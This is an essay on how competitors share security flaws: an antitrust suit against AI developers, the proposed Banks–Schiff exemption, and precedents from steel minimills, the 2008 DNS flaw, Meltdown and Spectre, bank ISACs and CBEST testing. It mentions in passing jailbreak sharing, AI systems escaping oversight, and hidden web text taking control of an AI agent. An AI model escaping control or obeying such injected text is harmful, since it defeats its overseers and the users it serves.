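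The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together and would profit from the result. The plaintiffs dispute the companies' right to settle the matter privately, arguing that the law does not let competitors decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

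These are all the plaintiffs' allegations, and no court had established any of them when Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* described the case in September. To get past the first stage, plaintiffs in such a case must give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Showing that several companies said or did similar things is not enough.

The weakest part of the suit is probably its claim that the companies made an agreement. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed, which suggests a proposal more than a completed deal, and praising an essay is not a promise to follow it. OpenAI's confirmed talks with Anthropic and Google are better evidence of joint action, but they concerned a standards body. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement slowed development and that subscribers lost something as a result. But if competitors did agree to slow down, doing so in public would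 not protect them.

The suit does not concern jailbreaks or test results, so even a victory for the plaintiffs would not make it illegal to share them. But it could still make companies less candid. Amodei openly raised a legal doubt about his own proposal, and the plaintiffs now cite that doubt against him, so other companies may raise such questions only with their lawyers.

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

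On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to that day's Congressional Record. Ten days later they introduced a revised version as a separate bill.

Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, list six risks on which companies could cooperate. An AI system might

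- fall into the hands of a hostile state, through theft or distillation, or serve such a state's purposes in some other way that threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape oversight or control;
- improve itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
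- be open to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state.

Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they meant to reduce and how far the restriction would go. The later bill expressly covers such agreements, while the July amendment had covered only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating the delays.

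The bill would clearly protect a list of jailbreaks that help people build weapons, but not a list of jailbreaks that produce defamation. It would protect a launch date only if the company needed to share it for security, because only an "insubstantial part" of an exchange may serve another purpose. The agreement to delay could become lawful if the flaw created one of the six risks.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit its use for purposes other than security. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their case or if the arrangement was likely to increase the risks overall.

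Banks's office says the bill rules out price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the clause that does so applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to joint delays. The companies would not need approval for a delay, and the bill sets no maximum length or waiting period. The government would also have to keep the companies' notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

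The protection is narrower than the 2015 Act's in that it covers only antitrust claims. The victim of an AI incident could still sue, and a regulator could still act on what it learned. The exception is a notice of a joint delay, which officials could use only to decide whether to seek a court order against the delay.

No form of the exemption had become law by autumn. The Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", meaning it remained available for later debate. The next day, senators failed to begin debating the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Representative Latta proposed a very similar one in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

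The separate bill has not advanced either. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) shows no action in the House since the bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Congress still had to negotiate the final defence bill on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). It is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the exemption.

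### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty prevents useful conversations. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that may affect other companies has to ask a lawyer before calling a colleague elsewhere, and often won't bother. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite legal uncertainty as a central reason they don't cooperate more. It also quotes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

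Smaller companies may need legal clarity most, since they have fewer lawyers and don't belong to the Forum. Supporters include Google; Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health organisations; and the advocacy group Encode AI, whose co-director argued that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

That remark also raises doubt about the evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and antitrust law gives them a respectable excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, and the Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Just Security article's writers also have an interest, since they drafted a version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

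Critics fear that an exemption would protect collusion. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Companies that jointly delay a release also spend less on competing with each other. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that in October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Koenig describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

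The half of the Banks–Schiff bill that exempts sharing flaws would probably legalise little that is now illegal. Just Security says the 2015 Act similarly may not have moved the legal boundaries far but made them much clearer. That clarity is useful, and the danger of collusion is small because knowing about a jailbreak does little to help competitors raise prices.

An exemption for joint delays would permit agreements that courts might otherwise condemn outright. Outsiders may be unable to tell a genuine safety delay from a commercially convenient one, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Congress could pass the first half without this exemption. If it includes the exemption, it could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring official approval for each delay, a fixed end date and later publication of the reasons.

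### Lawsuits, trade secrets and investors

An antitrust exemption would not remove the other legal risks of admitting a flaw, the most obvious of which is a lawsuit by someone the flaw has harmed. American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, and plaintiffs can demand internal messages before trial. Suppose a developer tells a competitor on 1 March that its own agent can leak passwords, and a customer loses money to that flaw on 1 April. The customer can use the message to prove that the developer had known about the danger for a month.

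Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. The rule encourages companies to fix flaws, but it doesn't exclude earlier messages that describe the flaw. If lawyers led the investigation, sending their report to a competitor may also end the confidentiality that normally protects legal advice.

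Staying silent about a flaw can expose a developer to more liability than disclosing it, because a jury may think worse of a developer that knew and warned nobody than of one that acted at once. Disclosure adds legal risk mainly when a developer warns others and then leaves its own product unrepaired.

Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can send test results to a competitor under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection, but if it sends them in a casual email, a court may decide that they are no longer a trade secret. Test methods may belong to a contractor, in which case the developer needs the contractor's permission to share them. Details of an attack are usually easier to release than the design of the filter that stops it.

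Companies that sell shares also have duties to investors. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A jailbreak would rarely qualify, but an AI agent breaking into customers' systems might. Rules against fraud also apply to private companies that raise money. If a developer tells competitors about a grave flaw while assuring investors that its safeguards work, investors could use what it told competitors as evidence in a lawsuit.

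### European competition law

The European Union draws similar lines. Article 101 of its founding treaty separates agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those a regulator must judge by their effects. Exchanging plans for future prices normally falls into the first group, and an agreement to hold back products probably would too. Sharing a list of jailbreaks would probably be acceptable in both the European Union and the United States.

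European law is stricter about receiving information. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to break competition law. The court presumes that companies that stay active in the market take account of what they have heard. In Europe, a developer that receives a competitor's launch date should therefore object clearly and not just ignore it.

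The EU also gives companies more guidance. The European Commission published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023, with a chapter on exchanging information, while the American agencies have withdrawn theirs. Under EU law, an agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if the companies prove that it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A joint safety delay might meet these conditions, but the companies would have to judge that themselves and could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they were wrong. The Banks–Schiff bill would not protect them from those fines because it would change only American law.

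## Engineers at rival firms who shared through personal ties

Engineers at rival companies have long helped each other without a contract, even though their employers often consult lawyers before sharing anything with a competitor. An engineer with a problem calls someone at a rival firm, perhaps a person they met at a conference, and then owes that person a favour. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, published a study of such favours among American steelmakers in 1987.

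### The steel minimills

A minimill makes steel by melting scrap in an electric furnace. About 40 American companies ran minimills at the time. Von Hippel chose the four largest, plus six others at random, and interviewed their managers, mostly by telephone. He asked whether they developed methods that competitors would want, and whether they shared them. Some managers mentioned that Quanex, a Houston company, behaved differently, so he added it as an eleventh.

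*Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), a later version of von Hippel's study, reported that all ten of the original firms routinely traded know-how, meaning practical knowledge they could have kept secret. Some traded with direct competitors. Others tried to avoid this but knew their methods might reach competitors anyway. Firms sometimes trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. Only Quanex refused to trade. It thought it had nothing to learn from the others, and said secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steel, which it considered its real competitors.

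The managers knew what they were giving away and expected something similar in return. Nobody kept count of the favors, but engineers helped people who seemed likely to be useful later and withheld anything vital to their own firm. They sometimes misjudged what to withhold. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a particular shape, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. For comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981.

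Von Hippel could not check what the managers told him about their trading, although their separate accounts closely agreed. The study shows that competitors can trade this way but does not show that they usually do. In pilot interviews in other industries, he found such trading widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among companies that make parts from powdered metal.

### When trading pays

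Von Hippel explains the trading with a prisoner's dilemma. A piece of know-how earns a firm *R* if its trading partner also has it, and *R* + Δ*R* if the partner doesn't. Two firms each start with one piece the other lacks. If both share, each earns 2*R*. If neither shares, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. If only one shares, it earns *R* and the other earns 2*R* + Δ*R*.

With *R* = 10 and Δ*R* = 3, these results are 20, 13, 10 and 23. Subtracting 13 from each gives 7, 0, −3 and 10, the same as in the worked example at the start. The threshold above which repeated trading is worthwhile is therefore also 0.3, or Δ*R*/*R* in general. If Δ*R* is larger than *R*, both firms do better by keeping their secrets, however patient they are.

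Most know-how has a small Δ*R* because a competent engineer could work it out alone, given time and money. Von Hippel describes a maker of waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, whose machine kept jamming. Competitors had solved the problem by controlling the wood's moisture, and they explained this when asked. Without their help, the firm could have kept clearing the jams by hand.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they traded freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. They then stopped sharing anything that might affect the result, and started again after the award. In the model, the deadline raises Δ*R* because a competitor no longer has time to find the answer for itself. If Δ*R* rose from 3 to 12 for a few months, even engineers who had known each other for years would stop trading for that time.

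Informal trading takes little effort because two people who understand the subject can arrange a trade in one call. The person asking can test the advice immediately, and the person answering can tell from the questions whether the caller will be worth knowing. Von Hippel also suggests that engineers' interests may match those of their employers, because helping people at other firms may improve an engineer's chances of a job there, but nobody wants to hire someone who gives away vital secrets. The sales department's anger shows that the match isn't perfect.

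The model assumes that each firm loses something when a competitor learns its secret. Von Hippel thought competitors could also benefit from spreading some knowledge widely, such as knowledge of the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. Knowledge of a flaw that affects every competitor's product is similar, because no firm gains much by being the only one to have it.

### The Domain Name System flaw of 2008

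The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a web name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. A user's machine sends the name to a server called a resolver, which gets the address from other servers and stores it. If an attacker's false answer reaches the resolver before the real one, the resolver may send everyone who uses it to a copy of their bank's website.

Each question carried one of 65,536 possible numbers, and the resolver accepted only an answer with the same number. An attacker who guessed wrong had to wait, because the resolver then stored the true answer and didn't send the question again for some time. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker could request a series of random names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name made the resolver send a new question, which gave the attacker another guess.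 The forged answer also contained a false address for the real site, which the resolver stored if the number matched.

The fault lay in the design of DNS rather than in any company's product, as MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* explains, so nearly every DNS server had it. The practical remedy was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the server. With about 16,000 possible ports, an attacker had to guess one combination in roughly a billion. This made the attack much slower but did not remove the flaw.

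Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had helped develop DNS and knew most of the people responsible for it. Vixie warned him never to discuss the flaw on a mobile phone again. Vixie then called experts at competing companies and told most of them to fly to Seattle without saying why, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, We Have a Problem*. Sixteen people, including some from Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, met at a Microsoft office in nearby Redmond on 31 March. Many learned the reason only when Kaminsky began to speak, and they probably would not have made the trip for a stranger who refused to explain it.

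The group planned to release all the patches together on 8 July, so that one company's patch would not expose another's customers. Kaminsky would keep the details secret until a conference in early August, which gave administrators about a month to install the patches.

The federally funded CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) reached companies that Vixie's group didn't know. It had heard about the flaw on 19 March. After the meeting, it surveyed software makers, without describing the flaw, to find out which had written their own DNS software. It then sent an encrypted technical description and the timetable. It contacted about 150 vendors in all, according to CERT's own study of the case, *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008).

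The flaw stayed secret for the 14 weeks between the meeting and the patches. On 21 July, 13 days after the patches came out, someone posted the details online. Schneier argued in *The DNS Vulnerability* that a leak was inevitable because too many people knew and other experts could work out the details from the general idea. Attack software appeared two days after the leak, and CERT had confirmation of real attacks by 30 July.

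Nearly half of the machines that CERT sampled were probably still vulnerable when the details came out. Among home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70 to 47 per cent over the first weekend and changed little in the following week. Among servers, it started at 62 per cent and fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points in each later week, so it was about 44 per cent after two weeks. Large companies may have done better. *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (Jackson, 2008) reported Kaminsky's claim in August that 70 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had acted.

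Faber concluded that the long private period had added little risk and that the planned month would have been enough. After a month, 20 to 25 per cent of machines were still vulnerable, but most patching had stopped by then, so a longer delay would probably have protected few of them. The early leak did more damage, because the attacks began while many administrators were still installing the patch.

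### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors. Instead of sitting idle, a processor predicts which instruction comes next and starts work on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. A hostile program can use these traces to infer what other programs have in memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The danger is greatest in cloud computing, where many customers share one machine.

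Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in many companies' products, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Researchers elsewhere had found it independently. The chip makers could not repair it alone, because operating systems and web browsers had to change too. The table shows when some of the others heard. Its sources are SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), slides published by Kernel Recipes (2019), eWeek (2018), and Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018).

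| Who heard | When | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July 2017 | About 45 |
| Microsoft and Apple | August | 61–91 |
| Some Linux kernel developers, as a rumour | 25 October | 146 |
| Red Hat, officially | End of November | About 180 |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Shortly before Christmas | About 205 |
| Smaller cloud companies and the public | 3 January 2018 | 216 |

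Google's response team lost six weeks because Project Zero expected Intel to tell the rest of Google about the flaws, while the chip makers assumed that Project Zero already had.

For months, each company worked mostly by itself. The chip makers rarely spoke to each other, and the other companies dealt with the chip makers instead of with one another. Matt Linton of Google recalled that "we were all afraid to talk to one another". In early November, chip makers, researchers and a few affected companies met face to face. Their lawyers had first had to negotiate an agreement, according to SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown/Spectre backstory* (2018). Eric Doerr of Microsoft said that collaboration then improved by an order of magnitude. Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, took Microsoft through a defence he had developed.

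The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so six days early because outsiders spotted clues in Linux, whose developers work largely in public. They noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was accepting changes that slowed the system, which he normally resists. The secret had still lasted seven months while thousands of people worked on repairs. Kees Cook, who works on Linux security at Google, pointed out that a leak in July would have left everyone without a fix for months.

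### The complaints and the chip makers' reasons

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that his colleagues heard even the October rumour only because another large operating system company had pressed Intel to tell them. Intel then kept the Linux developers in separate groups. They already knew each other and had a working procedure for handling software flaws, but they could not use it. Lutomirski (2018) wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, "We weren't allowed to have a sane process". The Linux developers had contacts as good as the minimill engineers had, but they lacked the permission to talk that the engineers' managers had given.

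Smaller cloud companies also bought Intel's chips but had no warning. Jonathan Corbet, the editor of a Linux news site, said that giving early notice only to the largest providers would put everyone else at a competitive disadvantage. Divio, a small hosting company, had to switch customers' websites to read-only mode while it waited for repairs. Several providers that had no warning, including Scaleway, Packet and OVH, set up a shared chat channel to exchange fixes, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Amazon's cloud business later joined them.

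The US government's responders also learned about the flaws from the public announcement. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reports that none of the seven companies Congress questioned had given advance notice to CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's emergency response team for computer attacks. Yet Arm had told some customers within ten days of learning about the flaws. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a few Chinese customers knew before the US government did, which raised the question of whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws.

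In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) defended its decision to tell only companies that could help develop, test or install repairs. It argued that telling more people would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the repairs, and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. It also considered the risk to industrial control systems low, because most of them don't run unfamiliar programs. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the early disclosure came first. Companies also thought it unfair to tell some governments and not others, and governments can be customers and regulators as well as responders.

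These are good reasons for a small circle in the first months, when a warning without a repair would have helped few people, but they are weaker for December, when companies had repairs to test and administrators needed time to prepare. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the Senate on behalf of CERT/CC that the process had been "reasonably successful" but too concerned with preventing leaks. Some of the repairs caused new problems. One Windows update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting, and another let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributed such problems to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time.

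CERT/CC usually tells more companies than the chip makers did. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. Few of those cases were as dramatic as Meltdown, and he acknowledged that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But the record suggests that information can stay secret even when a coordinator has to share it with people it doesn't know personally.

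### The limits of personal ties

A personal network leaves people out even when nobody means to exclude them. Minimill engineers gave valuable advice only to people who could return it. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat, who pushed for other Linux companies to join the work on Meltdown, thought anyone who could "add value" should be included. That rule would still exclude a small hosting company that needs time to prepare but can't contribute to the repair.

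Firms also lose contacts when people change jobs. The engineers in von Hippel's study built up their own lists of useful people, and a firm has no obvious way to keep such a list when the engineer resigns. The DNS meeting depended heavily on Vixie. If he had retired the year before, Kaminsky might have struggled to find someone else whom so many competitors would trust without an explanation.

Reporting a hardware security problem to Linux developers used to depend on knowing the right person, but the developers have since written down a process. The kernel documentation page *Embargoed hardware issues* names three hardware security officers and describes encrypted mailing lists for secret work. A chip maker that knows nobody in the project can now find out whom to tell, and the project can replace an officer who leaves.

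However, a written procedure does not force a company to use it. When another processor flaw, L1TF, appeared in 2018, Intel told the Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other. Gleixner (2018) wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that the work went much better, but he thought this depended on the company that controlled the information telling developers in time and letting them speak freely.

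It was also hard to establish who was responsible for the secrecy around Meltdown. The companies told Congress that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them, while Linton of Google said that the chip makers "owned the embargo" and decided whom to tell. Both accounts may be partly true, since Project Zero set the deadline and the chip makers chose the recipients. But nobody was obliged to give an earlier warning to a small cloud company that wanted one, and the companies could tell Congress that they had followed normal industry practice.

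## Security warnings shared among banks and other firms

A bank can get security warnings from its competitors by joining its industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), even if its engineers know nobody at those firms. American ISACs began with a directive President Clinton signed in May 1998, which encouraged the private companies that run banks, power grids and telephone networks to set up centers for exchanging warnings with each other and with the government. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

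FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes the organization as a member-driven non-profit. According to the company directory Brandfetch, FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 members, including banks, credit unions, insurers and investment firms, in over 70 countries. Most of these firms could not have built personal contacts with all the others.

### How a warning reaches other banks

Suppose a criminal emails staff at one bank an invoice that installs a password-stealing program. The bank's security team notes the sender's address, the program's digital fingerprint and the server that collects the passwords, and submits these details to FS-ISAC. Under its *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC distributes alerts on its members' platform without naming the firm that supplied the information. Other members can then search their own mail for the invoice and block the server. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* also lets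 members share solutions, so the bank can explain how it removed the program.

FS-ISAC vets organisations before admitting them, and the agreement provides for sharing that is authenticated and, when appropriate, anonymous. A recipient can therefore know that a warning comes from a member without knowing which one. The sender is also hard to guess because FS-ISAC has thousands of members, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has only six.

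Members label information with colours from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system in computer security. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Amber information may also go to colleagues, and sometimes clients, who need it to protect themselves. Green information may go to the wider security community, and anyone may see information marked clear. FS-ISAC forbids members from passing red or amber information outside the membership. It suggests red where misuse could harm someone's privacy or reputation. The bank in the example might therefore mark the number of staff who opened the invoice red and the server's address green.

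A leak would usually do less damage here than at Gold Eagle, because the criminal already knows how the attack works. The criminal might learn that banks have noticed the attack and move to another server, whereas a leaked list of unrepaired software flaws would show attackers new ways to break in.

FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators, where anonymity is also a "cornerstone" of sharing. The separation probably makes banks more willing to use the main platform, because their alerts there go mostly to other potential victims rather than to officials who might fine them.

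### Whether members suffer less harm

There is little public evidence that ISAC members lose less to attackers than other firms do. The American Bankers Association lobbied to renew the 2015 law that protects information sharing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (2026). But the law costs banks very little, so their support doesn't show that sharing prevents losses.

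Comparing break-ins at members and non-members could easily mislead. Suppose large banks join an ISAC and each face 10 serious attacks a year, of which 20 per cent would succeed without any warnings. Membership cuts this to 15 per cent, so each large bank suffers 1.5 break-ins a year instead of 2. Small banks stay out and each face only 2 attacks a year, but 40 per cent succeed, so each suffers 0.8 break-ins. Each member suffers almost twice as many break-ins as each non-member, although membership has prevented a quarter of the break-ins it would have had.

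The comparison could also overstate the ISAC's benefit, since banks that can spare staff for it may have better security anyway. Non-members sometimes benefit too, for instance when a member's warning leads the police to shut down a criminal's server, which can make the difference between the groups look smaller. Members that learn what to look for may also discover break-ins they would otherwise have missed, which raises their recorded total.

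The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, has recommended that the national cyber director find ways to measure what threat sharing achieves, JD Supra reports. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) could start by counting how many members found or blocked an attack because of an alert. That count wouldn't show how much money each alert saved, but it would be more informative than the number of alerts.

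### The government's automated exchange

The US government has published detailed figures for its own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), but they measure activity, not benefit. AIS started in 2016 under the 2015 law, and the cybersecurity agency CISA runs it. Participants' computers send each other indicators, such as the address of a malicious server, in a standard format and in real time. Joining is free, and CISA removes the source's name.

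In the invoice example, the bank's system would send out the server's address, and other participants' systems could block it within minutes, before an analyst had read anything. But the address alone wouldn't show what the criminal was trying to do or why the bank's staff believed the invoice.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG). The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

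| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

An audit the inspector general published in September 2024 found that sharing fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped contributing. The agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

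The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting or keeping them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and one major organisation found the service only through its own research. CISA also planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS but never launched it, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. But half the participants had already left by the end of 2021, so the decision to stop promoting AIS cannot explain most of the loss.

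Another likely reason is that much of the information wasn't very useful. DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality, because few participants sent indicators back and CISA had too few staff. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress. Participants have since told CISA that picking out what matters to their own industry is a bigger problem than the volume. CISA now scores each item so that participants can filter what they receive.

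The recovery in 2024 is much weaker than it looks, because one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March, supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million indicators. The total also adds the collections together, so an indicator in two of them probably counts twice.

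AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all of them private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed found AIS useful, but organisations that had left might have disagreed.

A lack of legal protection is unlikely to be the main reason participants left, because the 2015 law protected them from lawsuits over sharing throughout the decline. Free-riding could explain the dependence on one or two large contributors, but not the departures, since free-riders would normally stay to collect the information. The number of organisations that left suggests they didn't think the indicators were worth the trouble of processing.

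### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA has also tried a channel that relies on conversation, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). CISA's director, Jen Easterly, announced it in August 2021, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon joined at the start. According to Lawfare's *Making the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Work*, supporters wanted government and companies to plan for attacks together, coordinate their defences and combine their information. They thought earlier efforts had mostly reacted to one incident at a time.

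JCDC was four months old when a flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021. Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and developers had built it into a huge number of products. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text, such as by typing it into a search box. CISA formed a group of senior people from JCDC's members to pool what they knew about where the flaw was and who was exploiting it. It also published a list of affected products and let outsiders add to the list. Indicators from AIS could help companies block known attackers, but many companies first had to find out which of their products contained Log4j.

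Conversations like these require staff who understand the problem. The Record reports that an advisory committee demanded changes to JCDC in June 2024, after several unnamed participants told Politico that it was mismanaged, had too few technical experts and was slow to act on their tips. An engineer who spends a day preparing a tip has little reason to prepare another if nothing comes of it.

JCDC also ran two tabletop exercises about AI, in which companies, federal agencies and foreign participants talked through invented incidents and decided what each would do. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to look beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents and find out what participants should share about AI.

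CISA used the lessons to write a playbook for developers, suppliers and users of AI systems, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains how to share AI-related cybersecurity information voluntarily with CISA and its partners through JCDC, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). A developer could use it to report the theft of a model, or an attack in which hidden text on a web page took control of an AI agent. A jailbreak that produces instructions for poison gas fits the playbook less well, as it does the 2015 law. It is unclear whether any developer used the playbook during the break-ins of 2026.

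Six months after CISA published the playbook, JCDC lost most of its support staff when its contract with the technology firm ICF expired on 25 July 2025. The number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security had not renewed the contract in time. Its secretary, Kristi Noem, had insisted that her office approve nearly every contract, and more than a thousand requests were reportedly waiting for approval.

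The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and kept in touch with other agencies. JCDC had only a small federal staff, including a few people who managed relations with more than 100 agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but declined to say what they were.

Job cuts have affected roughly a third of CISA's staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). In October 2026 the agency gave itself 60 days to begin reviewing its services, without saying which might shrink. Its new strategy still promises to combine the defences of government, industry and foreign partners, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). A month later, the White House said CISA was lifting its hiring limits and planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff,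 then at least 400 others, Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports. The announcement included no figure for JCDC. New employees would also need time to win back the trust of companies whose contacts had left.

### Tests on banks' live systems

FS-ISAC, AIS and JCDC mostly warn banks about attackers, while the Bank of England's CBEST scheme shows a bank whether its own defences would stop them. The Bank of England runs CBEST with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Hired testers attack the live systems of important British banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the authorities later publish common weaknesses without naming anyone. This makes CBEST the closest match in finance to sharing the results of security tests on AI models. CBEST turned ten in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST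 thematic*.

When the authorities want to test a large bank, the bank and its supervisors first agree which services to test, choosing ones whose failure would hurt customers or other banks, such as card payments. The bank then hires one specialist firm to gather intelligence and another to carry out the attack. Only a few of the bank's staff know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intruder.

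The intelligence firm then studies the bank as a criminal or a foreign spy would. It might learn from a job advertisement which software the bank uses, and from social media who works on the helpdesk. It turns what it finds into attack scenarios that are plausible and severe. In 2025, the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious employee.

Next, the testers try the scenarios on the bank's live systems, within limits the bank has agreed to. They might get in with a password an employee typed into a fake login page, find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet, and use it to reach the payment system. They record each step and whether anyone at the bank noticed.

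Finally, the testers go through the results with the bank and its supervisors, and the bank draws up a plan to repair the weaknesses. The authorities recommend that the bank deal with the greatest risks first, name the people responsible, and set deadlines. They also want banks to check that each repair works, because a bank can install a fix and still be exposed.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 such tests. The testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. They exploited weak passwords, employees with more access than they needed, and systems that banks had configured badly or hadn't updated. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some banks failed to separate their software development systems from the ones customers used, or had monitoring that missed the early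 stages of an attack.

The authorities link each weakness to a part of NIST's public cybersecurity framework, where a bank can look up possible remedies. They don't give enough detail for a criminal to repeat an attack. Their report is still much more useful than UK AISI's general finding that every AI system it tested had vulnerabilities, because a bank can use its list of weaknesses to check its own systems.

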